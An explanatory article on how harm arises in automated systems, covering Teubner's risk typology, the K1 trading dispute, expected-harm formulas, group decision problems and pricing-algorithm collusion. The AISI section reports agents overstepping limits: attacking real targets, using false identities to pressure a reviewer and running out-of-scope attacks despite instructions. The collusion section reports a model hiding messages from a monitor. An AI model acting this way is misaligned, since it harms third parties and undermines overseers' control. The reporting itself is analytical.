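# Sources of risk in interconnected automated systems and how to tell them apart

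## Kinds of risk in automated systems and who distinguished them

Automated systems such as trading programs, document classifiers and driverless cars can cause harm in at least three ways. A single system may make a bad decision by itself. A group of people or systems may make one together. Or several systems may each behave as their makers intended but cause damage because of the links between them or a part they share. Gunther Teubner, a German scholar of private law and legal sociology, published this division in 2018 and later developed it with Anna Beckers, a private-law scholar at Maastricht University. Other lawyers, computer scientists and financial supervisors classify these risks differently.

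Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, illustrate the division with three cases. In one, a Hong Kong investor named Li sued his broker, Costa, for $23 million over losses made by a trading computer called K1. K1 was supposed to predict movements in US stock futures from investor sentiment in online sources. It looked highly promising in simulations but regularly lost large sums in real trading. On 14 February 2018, a stop-loss order, which sells automatically when a price falls to a set level, cost Li more than $20 million. Beckers and Teubner call Li's suit the first known court claim over investment losses caused by an autonomous algorithm's decisions. They argue that current law leaves Li with the loss if Costa met all her duties as a broker.

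Their next case is fictitious but takes its setting from the Panama Papers, the leaked records of offshore companies. A consortium of journalists uses software to mark, sort and select passages from a huge number of documents. The software works as programmed, and the journalists check its selections diligently. The published story still accuses a firm that had no part in the scheme, and nobody can identify a single wrongful act that led to the accusation.

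The remaining case is the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in US stock prices. One trader had placed false orders to mislead other firms' programs, but Beckers and Teubner attribute most of the damage to high-frequency trading programs so similar in design that they reinforced one another's moves.

### Basic terms

An agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal someone has set for it. Lawyers also use the word for anyone who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. K1 was arguably an agent in both senses.

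Autonomy risk is the risk of harm from a decision that one system makes by itself and that the people who delegated the task did not foresee, as in Li's loss. Collective-action risk is the risk of harm from a joint decision or coordinated conduct by several people or systems, where nobody can trace the decision to one member. The false accusation is an example, and a price-fixing ring among sellers would be another, whether they are people, programs or both. Interconnection risk is the risk of harm from links or shared parts among systems that make no joint decision, as in the flash crash.

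Automated systems can fail together in two ways. In a cascade, a failure passes from one system to the next along the links between them. For example, a car that receives a false obstacle warning may brake and send the warning on to the cars behind. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at the same time because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw, even if they are not connected to each other. Two hospitals that run the same faulty database, for instance, can both lose their records on the same morning. Cutting the links between systems stops a cascade but does not prevent a common-cause failure.

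The branching ratio measures how readily a cascade spreads, as the average number of further systems that one failed system causes to fail. With a ratio of 0.5, one initial failure leads on average to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 failures in all, and the cascade dies out. With a ratio above 1, each round of failures tends to be larger than the last, and the cascade can continue until it has few systems left to reach.

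Expected shortfall is the average loss in a specified share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. If the five largest of 100 equally likely losses are 10, 12, 15, 23 and 40 million dollars, the expected shortfall at 5% is 20 million. The average over all 100 cases could be small and would not show how large the worst losses are.

In a counterfactual test, an investigator changes one element of a case, reruns it and checks whether the harm still occurs. For example, an investigator with a good market simulator could delete one trader's orders from the record and see whether prices still collapse.

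"Systemic risk" has two largely unrelated meanings. In finance, it is the risk that a whole system, such as the banking system or a market, fails. In the European Union's AI Act, it is a risk tied to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, and a single model can pose it.

A system is opaque when people know it is operating and need to understand its workings or reasons, but cannot. Hidden operation occurs when a system does something that the people affected by it or responsible for it do not know is happening. For example, a loan applicant faces opacity if she knows that a program refused her but cannot learn why, and hidden operation if she wrongly believes that a bank clerk refused her. Both make it harder to tell where harm came from. They can also contribute to harm, for instance when an operator leaves a fault uncorrected because nothing reveals it.

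### Teubner's three risks

Teubner came to his division from an older question in private law, whether anything other than a human being or a human organisation can act in the legal sense. Teubner (2007), in *Rights of Non-humans?*, treated electronic agents and animals as new actors in politics and law. Teubner (2018), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, named three risks of autonomous software: *Autonomierisiko*, from decisions that software agents take on their own; *Verbundrisiko*, from close cooperation between people and software agents; and *Vernetzungsrisiko*, from computers closely integrated with other computers. The English translations vary. *Verbundrisiko* is "composite risk" in the abstract of the 2018 article and "association risk" in *Digital Personhood?*, a short English summary by Teubner. *Vernetzungsrisiko* is "network risk" in that summary and the risk of "interconnectivity"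 in his later work with Beckers.

The autonomy risk begins where software decides under uncertainty. Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, a shorter restatement for a legal blog, gives three conditions for autonomous action in the legal sense:

1. The programming obliges the software to decide between alternatives.
2. The software has to make that decision by optimising several criteria.
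3. A programmer can neither explain the behaviour afterwards nor predict it beforehand, and can only correct it after the event.

The test does not require intelligence or consciousness. It does not even require that the software learn by itself, because Teubner thinks it wrong to make victims wait for compensation until programs can correct their own code. He also separates the autonomy risk from the risk posed by dangerous objects, such as a boiler that bursts or a computer that malfunctions. A trading program, however, may make a bad decision without malfunctioning, and a court then has to judge the decision itself.

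The third condition makes opacity part of the definition of autonomy. With better methods of explaining software, fewer programs would count as autonomous, even if they all kept making the same decisions and causing the same losses. This is a reason to define autonomy risk by what the people who delegated the task foresaw, and to treat opacity separately.

Teubner admits that his account of the association risk is much less certain. He argues that a human-machine association, like a formal organisation, develops its own order of preferences and its own view of itself, and that its members act for the association rather than for themselves. Economists tend to reject this picture, and Beckers and Teubner report that many of them regard a collective actor as a convenient name for a bundle of contracts between individuals. A sceptic might add that a decision only seems "joint" because the records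 are poor, and that complete logs would show which contribution decided the outcome. The fictitious Panama Papers case partly answers this objection. Logs in that case would show who did what, but they would not reveal a fault, because each participant did the assigned task properly.

On network risk, Teubner argues that dense computer networks undermine the assumption that separate, identifiable actors exist, and make it difficult or impossible to establish who acted and what chain of causes led to the harm. He therefore proposes holding a legally defined pool of participants responsible for the harm.

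### Three kinds of machine behaviour

The 2018 article did not rest on any technical classification, but Beckers and Teubner took one from *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), which sets out a programme for studying algorithms as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings as well as how they work inside. Rahwan and colleagues sort such studies by scale. Individual machine behaviour concerns one algorithm, which a researcher may compare with itself under changing conditions or with other algorithms under the same conditions. Collective machine behaviour concerns interactions between machines, as in robot swarms, the bots that edit Wikipedia, and flash crashes. Hybrid human-machine behaviour concerns interactions between machines and people, such as the effect of news filters on public opinion.

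Beckers and Teubner attach one risk to each type of behaviour: autonomy risk to individual behaviour, association risk to hybrid behaviour and interconnectivity risk to collective behaviour. They connect technology to liability through "socio-digital institutions", meaning settled social expectations about what algorithms do in a given setting, because they think lawyers cannot derive liability directly from the technology. For example, a person who delegates a task to a program enters the institution of "digital assistance". Treating the program as a representative whose mistakes bind its principal makes sense only within that institution, and the same code might count as a mere tool in a different setting.

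The two schemes correspond only loosely. Researchers choose the scale at which they study a system, and that choice does not establish where a harm came from. They can study the flash crash at the individual scale, by examining one firm's program, or at the collective scale, by examining the market. Hybrid behaviour also covers much more than the association risk. A news filter that shifts its readers' opinions is hybrid in Rahwan's sense, even though the filter and its readers decide nothing together. *Human-machine social systems* (2024), which extends this line of research, treats people and machines as parts of one social system whose collective outcomes need not follow from individual behaviour. On that view, the distinction between "collective" and "hybrid" is slight, since most markets full of programs also contain people.

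Collective machine behaviour is easy to confuse with collective action. Rahwan and colleagues use the first term for whatever happens when machines interact, whether or not they coordinate, and it corresponds to interconnection risk. Collective action requires a joint decision or coordinated conduct, and its human-machine form appears in the typology under "hybrid". The flash crash was collective behaviour but not collective action, because the trading programs interacted without coordinating.

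The schemes differ in how they classify a group of software agents that plan and act together without a human member. Beckers and Teubner describe interconnectivity as algorithms interacting without human interference, which would put such a group under their third heading. If the deciding factor is coordination, the group belongs with collective action. The second classification is more useful to an investigator because coordination leaves evidence such as messages, divided tasks and shared plans, while for an uncoordinated failure the investigator has to reconstruct events from timing, links and common components.

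### "Invisible machines"

To describe the interconnectivity risk, Beckers and Teubner borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's phrase that society is in contact with "invisible machines". Luhmann held that society consists of communications, not people, but that things outside communication can constantly influence it, as a speaker's private thoughts influence a conversation without being part of it. He called such a lasting relation structural coupling. Beckers and Teubner apply this idea to swarms of algorithms. People cannot address the swarm or get an answer from it, and they encounter it only through its effects, such as sudden price changes.

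Luhmann was more tentative. *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology* quotes a passage from his *Theory of Society* in which he raises the possibility that computers might establish an independent structural coupling with consciousness or communication, and concludes that nobody can yet judge the consequences. Hippe (2024), in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, holds that he left the matter open on purpose. The application to algorithmic swarms therefore comes more from Beckers and Teubner than from Luhmann.

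Beckers and Teubner use "invisible" to stress that the network is opaque and that people cannot enter into any exchange with it. The word does not mean secret here, since every broker knows that programs trade on the stock market.

### Rival divisions

Herbert Zech, a Berlin law professor, distinguishes risks by the technology that creates them: robotics, learning ability and connectivity (*Risiken digitaler Systeme*, 2020; *Liability for AI*, 2021). Robotics links digital systems to physical sensors and motors, so software can injure people or damage property without a human step in between. Learning ability lets data change a system's behaviour after programming, which makes the behaviour harder to predict and explain and shifts part of the control from the programmer to whoever trains the system. Connectivity exposes a system to attack and to faulty data from elsewhere, and it makes causation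 harder to prove. If a driverless car hits someone, the car is easy to identify, but the cause may be data from another vehicle or from a platform.

Zech holds that liability should follow control, and his categories work well for finding out who controls a risk. His category of learning ability is close to the autonomy risk, and connectivity is close to the interconnection risk. Robotics, however, is a way for harm to reach the physical world and can accompany any source of risk. He has no separate category for joint decisions.

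In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify what can go wrong among several AI systems, rather than within a single one. They distinguish three failure modes by the agents' goals and the behaviour people want from them. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, as in a market.

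Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where agents hold private information;
- network effects, where small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole group's behaviour;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other;
- problems of commitment and trust;
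- emergent agency, where a combination of harmless systems acquires new goals or capabilities;
- multi-agent security, meaning new threats and weak points that arise when agents interact.

This taxonomy is for planning research and preventive measures, and its categories do not match Teubner's. Collusion is collective action, but miscoordination is nearly the reverse, since the agents fail to act together. "Network effects" includes both cascades, in which errors propagate, and common-cause failures, in which systems fail together because they are alike. Emergent agency falls between interconnection and collective action because parts that start out merely linked may end up behaving as one actor.

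Finance uses a coarser split between model risk and systemic risk. Model risk is the risk that one firm loses money because its model is wrong or because staff misuse it. Systemic risk concerns the market or the banking system as a whole. Supervisors can use the split to decide whether to inspect a firm's controls or watch the connections and similarities among firms. The split does not separate traders who agree to sell together from traders who sell together because their models are alike, which is the distinction a prosecutor would care about most.

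| Division | Categories | Use | What it does not separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zech | Robotics, learning ability, connectivity | Finding who controls a risk and should be liable | Joint decisions from other interactions |
| Hammond and colleagues | Three failure modes, seven risk factors | Planning research and prevention for groups of agents | Cascades from common causes, both under network effects |
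| Finance | One model's risk, the whole system's risk | Dividing supervision between firms and the system | Agreed conduct from similar conduct |

Under any of these divisions, an event can have more than one source. Hammond and colleagues note that their factors may overlap, and Zech expects new risks especially where his three technologies combine. In Beckers and Teubner's account of the flash crash, one trader's fraud triggered it, similar programs were running across the market, and feedback between those programs caused most of the damage. They still assign the crash to interconnectivity because they consider the feedback its immediate cause. Their liability rules apply in a fixed order, with the collective rule used only where the rule for a single agent fails and the pooled rule only where both fail. This order gives each claim one legal answer, but it does not show that the harm had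 one cause.

An investigator cannot always say how much each cause contributed to a crash. Suppose that a simulated crash no longer occurs when the investigator deletes the false orders, and also does not occur when the orders stay but the programs differ more from one another. The crash then required both the false orders and the similarity of the programs, so it would make no sense to attribute 60% of it to one and 40% to the other.

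## Harm from one system's independent decision

Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent to cut the electricity bill by a tenth and gives it control of the kitchen equipment. The agent compares the possible savings and switches off the cold store every night, because it uses the most power. The bill falls as the owner wanted, but the food spoils. The cold store, the meter and the power company's computers all work properly. The example meets the four conditions for autonomy risk: the owner sets the goal, the agent chooses the means, the owner does not foresee that choice, and the choice is enough to cause the loss.

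### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", the power to decide what to aim at, from "solution autonomy", the power to decide how to get there. In this account, only the human user has goal autonomy, and the user grants solution autonomy to the agent. The agent can also change its methods as new information arrives, use other AI systems and tools, and act directly on the outside world, such as by making payments.

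If a program only recommends actions, a person still decides whether to take them. Reed and colleagues warn that staff may come to approve whatever the program recommends. The program then has solution autonomy in practice, even if the firm's procedures require a person to decide.

An action can be both a means and a goal. Switching off the cold store is a means of cutting the bill, and it is also the goal of the agent's next few commands. An owner who asks for "higher profits" leaves the agent to choose far more of these intermediate goals than one who asks for a lower electricity bill, and is less likely to foresee them all.

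Employees also choose how to carry out their tasks, but Reed and colleagues argue that agents pose a separate problem because they are harder to predict. An agent imitates causal reasoning, so it may mistake a correlation for a cause. It may accept risks that its user would refuse, and the user may not notice. Its behaviour can also drift as it interacts with its surroundings, and its explanation of a choice may be unreliable. Reed and colleagues take these points from earlier literature and do not measure how much less predictable agents are than employees.

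The developer of a model knows many of its weaknesses but not what each customer will do with it, and the customer may not know about those weaknesses. Both may therefore fail to foresee a harm that they could have predicted by combining what they know.

### Expected harm from one agent

Banks have a standard formula for the average loss on a loan: the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt that the bank then loses, times the amount outstanding. For a loan of $1 million with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss after default, the expected loss is $8,000. Two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula to a single agent:

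expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The expected harm from a system's mistake is the probability of the mistake, times the harm in each case, times the number of cases affected, which is called the "blast radius". Suppose an agent that issues refunds for a shop has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of adopting a wrong refund rule, and that the mistake would cost $50 per customer account and affect 20,000 accounts. The expected harm is 0.001 × $50 × 20,000 = $1,000 a week. If the shop requires a person's approval after the first 200 refunds, the mistake can affect only 200 accounts, and the expected harm falls to $10 a week.

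The average is a poor guide to a bad week, which would cost $1 million without the approval rule. Multiplying three averages can also understate the expected harm when the factors rise together. Suppose one week in ten is busy. In busy weeks the chance of a wrong rule is 0.55% and the reach is 110,000 accounts, and in quiet weeks they are 0.05% and 10,000. The average probability is still 0.1% and the average reach still 20,000, but the expected harm is now $3,250 a week, more than three times the earlier figure. Bankers call the equivalent problem in lending "wrong-way risk", and Nagaraj and Lee simulate it for agents.

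The comparison with banking fails when the harm is irreversible. A bank holds capital against unusually large losses, which works because later income can replace the lost money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent, since no reserve can undo the release of a confidential file. They also prove that detection and attempts at reversal cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the action in time, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption.

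The paper is preliminary, and Nagaraj and Lee present its views as their own, not the Federal Reserve's. They have not calibrated its illustrative numbers to any real deployment, and they describe estimating probabilities, severities and reach from real data as an unsolved problem. For now, the formula is mainly useful for showing what an operator can change: the agent's tendency to take harmful actions, the damage each action does, or the number of people and systems it can affect.

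### The K1 trading program

The dispute over K1, the trading program that lost Samathur Li's money, is a less clear example of autonomy risk than Beckers and Teubner suggest. Raffaele Costa's firm, Tyndaris, managed the account for Li's company. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), a law firm's account of the pleadings, reports that Li's company wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. Live trading began in December 2017. At its peak, K1 managed $2.5 billion for Li, of which $250 million was his own cash and the rest borrowed.

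Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) reconstructs the largest loss from court filings. On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of futures on the S&P 500, a US share index, on a prediction that the index would rise. The index fell after new figures showed that US inflation had risen faster than expected, and a stop-loss set at 1.4% closed the position at a loss of $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, the reach was $1.5 billion and the severity about 1.4%, but the case gives no way to estimate the probability.

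The parties disagreed about how much of this was K1's decision. Li claimed that Costa had promised a program that would set its own stop-loss each day according to market conditions. Costa denied it and said he had told Li that people would set the level. Daniel Mattes, whose Austrian company 42.cx developed K1, told reporters that it only produced signals about investors' mood, and that Tyndaris decided whether and how to act on them. If Mattes was right, the loss came from a machine's prediction combined with trading rules that people had chosen.

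It is also doubtful that the loss was unforeseen. Anyone who hands money to a trader expects some bad trades, which is why stop-losses exist. Li could not have foreseen that particular order on that morning, but if autonomy risk requires only that nobody predicted the exact act, it covers almost every loss from a delegated decision. A more useful test is whether the people who delegated the task foresaw that *kind* of act. By that test, the restaurant agent's decision to let food spoil is an example of autonomy risk, but an ordinary losing bet on share prices is not.

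Tyndaris sued first, for $3 million in unpaid fees, and Li's company countersued for $23 million, according to Bloomberg's *'Captain Magic' Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund* (2019). The countersuit accused Tyndaris of misrepresenting what K1 could do, so it concerned human statements more than the machine's decision. The parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), and the English High Court never ruled on the questions about K1. No court has therefore confirmed the gap in the law that Beckers and Teubner illustrate with this case.

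### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

K1 is a single case, so it cannot show how often agents make harmful choices. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, unintentionally gathered evidence that comes closer to showing this. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, across seven models, of a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to solve a challenge in a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

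AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people or organisations on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious episode, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
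|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 comes from subtracting the one run in which GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions from the total. The overall 8% depends on the mix of models in the exercise, so the separate rates for each model are more informative. At most, these rates estimate the first factor in the formula, the probability of a harmful action, and only under these test conditions. Multiplying them by a severity and a reach taken from ordinary use would give a meaningless figure.

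AISI assessed the agents independently, but one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used this material, so some of the ten runs may show one agent influencing another as well as a single agent's choice. AISI also traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity, so they are not 19 independent events.

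The evaluators' setup also contributed. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within the permitted limits. The evaluators also had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour. The agents were still pursuing the assigned goal, but by means that AISI had not anticipated.

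Such behaviour is easier to foresee now that AISI has published its findings. Any definition of autonomy risk that depends on foresight could therefore classify the same act as autonomy risk in July and as a known hazard in September. An investigator can avoid this inconsistency by asking what the people in charge foresaw when they delegated the task. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

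A later AISI experiment used only simulated targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its filters off, completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after the evaluators rewrote the instructions to limit the scope explicitly. The models may have behaved differently because they detected signs of a simulation, which the institute considers the main limitation. These figures and the July figures do not show a trend, because these count completed attacks while the July figures count any unsanctioned action against real targets.

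### Recurrence when the system runs alone

If one system's decision was enough to cause a harm, the harm should recur when that system runs alone in the same situation. To check this, an investigator restores the original goal, tools and inputs, disconnects the other systems and runs the case again. One repeat is rarely enough, because an agent may act differently each time. If a harmful act occurs in 8% of runs, ten independent repeats will miss it about 43% of the time, and an investigator needs about 36 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

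AISI came close to such a test in a follow-up study of Mythos 5, described in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The researchers restarted the model from a standard summary of its earlier actions, and it consistently took unsanctioned actions again. Its attack rate did not fall even when they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. This is good evidence that the behaviour comes from the model and does not depend on fresh contact with other agents. But the summary placed the model partway through its earlier course of action, so the study shows more about whether it would continue than whether it would start.

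A system that makes mistakes only on inputs from other systems is harder to classify. Suppose an insurer's program handles claims correctly when people write them, but misreads the dates in claims written by another company's program and pays the wrong amounts. When tested alone, it makes no mistakes on claims from people but repeats its mistakes on stored copies of the machine-written claims. The test should use the stored copies, because the "same situation" has to include the inputs that the system received.

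Even so, the wrong payments required both the weakness in the insurer's program and its link to the other program, and repairing either would have prevented them. An investigator should therefore run the system once with the stored inputs and once with ordinary ones. If the harm occurs both times, the system's own decision is enough to explain it, but if it occurs only with the stored inputs, the link also contributed. AISI could apply the same comparison to the July runs in which agents found another agent's messages, by repeating those runs with the messages removed.

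Rerunning one system on its stored inputs is less useful when systems respond to each other continuously. Suppose two sellers' programs each set a price in response to the other's last price. If one program sets a different price in the rerun, the other's recorded responses no longer apply, and the investigator has to run both programs together to learn what would have happened.

A harm that recurs when a system is tested alone may still come from a shared flaw or an ordinary malfunction. Two hospitals with the same faulty database could each lose their records when tested separately, although neither database made a decision in any useful sense. Before attributing a harm to one system's independent decision, an investigator has to check that the system was choosing between actions and that its parts were working, and then test whether other systems built from the same parts fail in the same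 way.

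## Harm from collective action

Some harms do not recur when an investigator tests each participant alone, because the participants produced them together. People and software may each make part of a decision, with none of them making all of it. Agents may also coordinate, for example by keeping prices high when their owners are supposed to compete.

### The discursive dilemma

A group can reach a decision that most of its members reject, even if every member reasons correctly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the "discursive dilemma". Suppose three newspaper editors agree to accuse a firm of tax evasion only if it controlled a certain offshore account and the account hid taxable income.

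| Editor | Did the firm control the account? | Did the account hide taxable income? | Accuse the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the editors vote directly on the accusation, they reject it by two votes to one. If they vote on the two questions separately, each passes by two votes to one, so they publish the accusation. The majority's answers contradict each other even though each editor's answers are consistent.

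If three people answered both questions by tossing coins, this pattern would appear in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9% of the time. With a third question, such as whether the documents are genuine, the group can make an accusation that every member rejects. This happens when each editor doubts a different point, because each point still passes by two votes to one.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on linked questions if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, gives all members equal weight and treats all questions alike. Editors who vote only on the separate questions no longer treat all questions alike, because they don't vote on the conclusion.

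### The Panama Papers case

Beckers and Teubner classify the false accusation in their fictitious Panama Papers case as "collective moral responsibility" because no single participant did anything wrong. They do not say how the newsroom combined its findings, but the discursive dilemma is one possible mechanism.

Suppose two journalists and the program each assess whether the documents are genuine, whether the firm controlled the account and whether the account hid income. The newsroom accepts any point that at least two of the three support. If each supports a different two of the three points, all three points pass and the newspaper accuses the firm. Neither journalist would have accused the firm based on their own assessment, and the program would not have classified it as a participant.

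A real newsroom would more likely divide the questions than vote on them. The program might link the firm to the account, one journalist might establish what the account was for, and another might write the story. Each would rely on the others' results, and nobody would assess the accusation as a whole. Beckers and Teubner (2022), in *Mensch-Algorithmus-Hybride als Quasi-Organisationen?*, argue that when human and machine actions are so closely intertwined, the group's conduct has no linear connection to what each participant did. For such cases they propose "enterprise liability", which would hold the members of the association liable for its decision. In their account, an association has an internal division of labour, pooled resources and assigned powers, so looking something up in a search engine would not be enough to create one.

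When journalists use a program to match names and then make a false accusation, it may be unclear whether the accusation was a collective decision, because a program can work as its makers intended and still make mistakes. If the program wrongly matches names in 1 of every 1,000 passages, it will produce about 100 false matches in 100,000 passages, and journalists who catch 95% of them will miss about five. If one of those five led to the accusation, an investigator could trace the harm to that match and an inadequate check. The accusation is a collective decision only if each contribution was reasonable on the evidence available and the error came from combining them.

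### Whether groups act

Economists who reject the idea of a collective actor are usually methodological individualists, who explain social events entirely by the choices of individual people. They would say that in the editors' case, three people answered some questions, somebody had earlier chosen a rule for combining the answers, and the group did nothing beyond what these people did.

Pettit's reply starts from the discursive dilemma. A group that has to give reasons for its decisions will eventually contradict itself if it follows the majority on every question. If the editors have already declared that the firm controlled the account and that the account hid income, they must either accuse the firm or withdraw an earlier finding, even if most of them oppose the accusation. The group's position therefore cannot be inferred from its members' positions on the same question. Pettit concludes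 that such a group is an agent with judgments of its own.

Philip Pettit gives a practical argument for holding groups responsible in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). If only individuals can be held responsible, people can organise a group in which every member has an excuse and nobody answers for the harm. His example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to punish.

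The editors' answers and their voting rule together determine the group's decision, so the reply does not prove that a group is something over and above its members. But an investigator who asks each editor "Did you decide to accuse the firm?" may hear "no" from all of them, and then has to examine the rule. An individualist can accept this and blame whoever chose the rule. That person may have had a good reason, since voting on separate questions gives a newspaper a set of findings it can defend in print. If the rule was reasonable, no individual is at fault, and the remaining dispute is about who should bear the loss.

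Pettit's argument is harder to extend to software. He holds a group responsible only if it can judge the value of its options and act on that judgment. A program that sorts documents cannot do this, but the people working with it may be able to do it for the whole group. Beckers and Teubner say his argument is also relevant to algorithmic action, but they do not explain how a program would contribute to the group's judgment.

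### Collusion and emergent agency

Collusion usually means secret cooperation between parties at the expense of others, as when firms agree to overcharge their customers. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion more broadly, as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their definition requires neither a breach of existing law nor intent, which is hard to attribute to a simple trading program. It also covers agents that have no reason to compete but cooperate towards something people do not want.

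Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. This distinction is less useful for software, since agents can hide messages in ordinary text. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time, even though an equally capable model was monitoring the exchange. However, matching decisions do not prove that agents communicated, because the decisions may have a common cause, such as the same training data.

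Hammond and colleagues think that emergent agency could appear in groups of AI systems, much as a termite colony can build a mound although a single termite may be unable to. They give the example of three narrow programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals, which might be able to design dangerous compounds when combined. As an example of emergent goals, they imagine moderation bots on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, although each bot is only supposed to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content.

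Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a group when this helps to predict its behaviour. This makes the idea testable, but the test is easy to pass, since one could predict a river's course fairly well by supposing that it "wants" to reach the sea. A stricter test would be to block the group's usual route and observe whether its members find another way to the same result. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which collective agency among advanced AI agents had posed an obvious risk, but in July 2026 a large group of agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face.

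### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

The best-known experiment on algorithmic collusion used much simpler programs than today's agents. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers whose programs each chose one of 15 prices in every period. The programs remembered only the previous period's two prices, so they could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. They could not exchange messages, and nobody instructed them to collude.

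Each program used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the long-run value of every price in every situation. After each period, the program updates the estimate for the price it has just tried:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (current profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

In the main experiment, the learning rate, α, was 0.15 and the weight on future profit, δ, was 0.95. If the old value was $100, the current profit was $6 and the best value in the next situation was $110, the new value would be 0.85 × $100 + 0.15 × ($6 + 0.95 × $110) ≈ $101.58. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimated values.

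The economists ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They treated learning as complete once both strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which usually took between several hundred thousand and several million periods. They then calculated how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

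The average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. If each seller would earn $100 under competition and $200 if the two acted as a monopoly, a gain of 85% would mean a profit of $185.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. They report that the programs punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to the earlier prices. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each program's strategy was the best response to the other's in the situations that actually arose. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered much less, the profit gain fell to 16%, as one would expect if the threat of punishment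 was keeping prices high.

### A challenge to the punishment explanation

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. After training, they switched off learning and forced one program in each pair to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded with a lower price in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both returned to their earlier prices or price cycle. In 92% of pairs, the price cut lost money overall. On average, it raised profit by 0.035 in the first period but reduced later profits by 0.208, in the simulation's units.

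So far, the results agreed with the 2020 study. But when the researchers forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other still cut its own price in 960 pairs. A rise gives the rival more customers, so there was no obvious reason to punish it. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices or cycle from all 225 possible situations, so they would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of untrained, randomly generated strategies returned in 70% of trials, although they took almost three times as long as trained pairs.

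Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable response to each program's fixed strategy, including plans that departed from the usual prices for many periods. That response would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found these more profitable responses, rather than because of the threat of punishment. Their main training runs stopped after 2 million steps, whether or not the strategies had settled, but the average gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until their strategies were stable.

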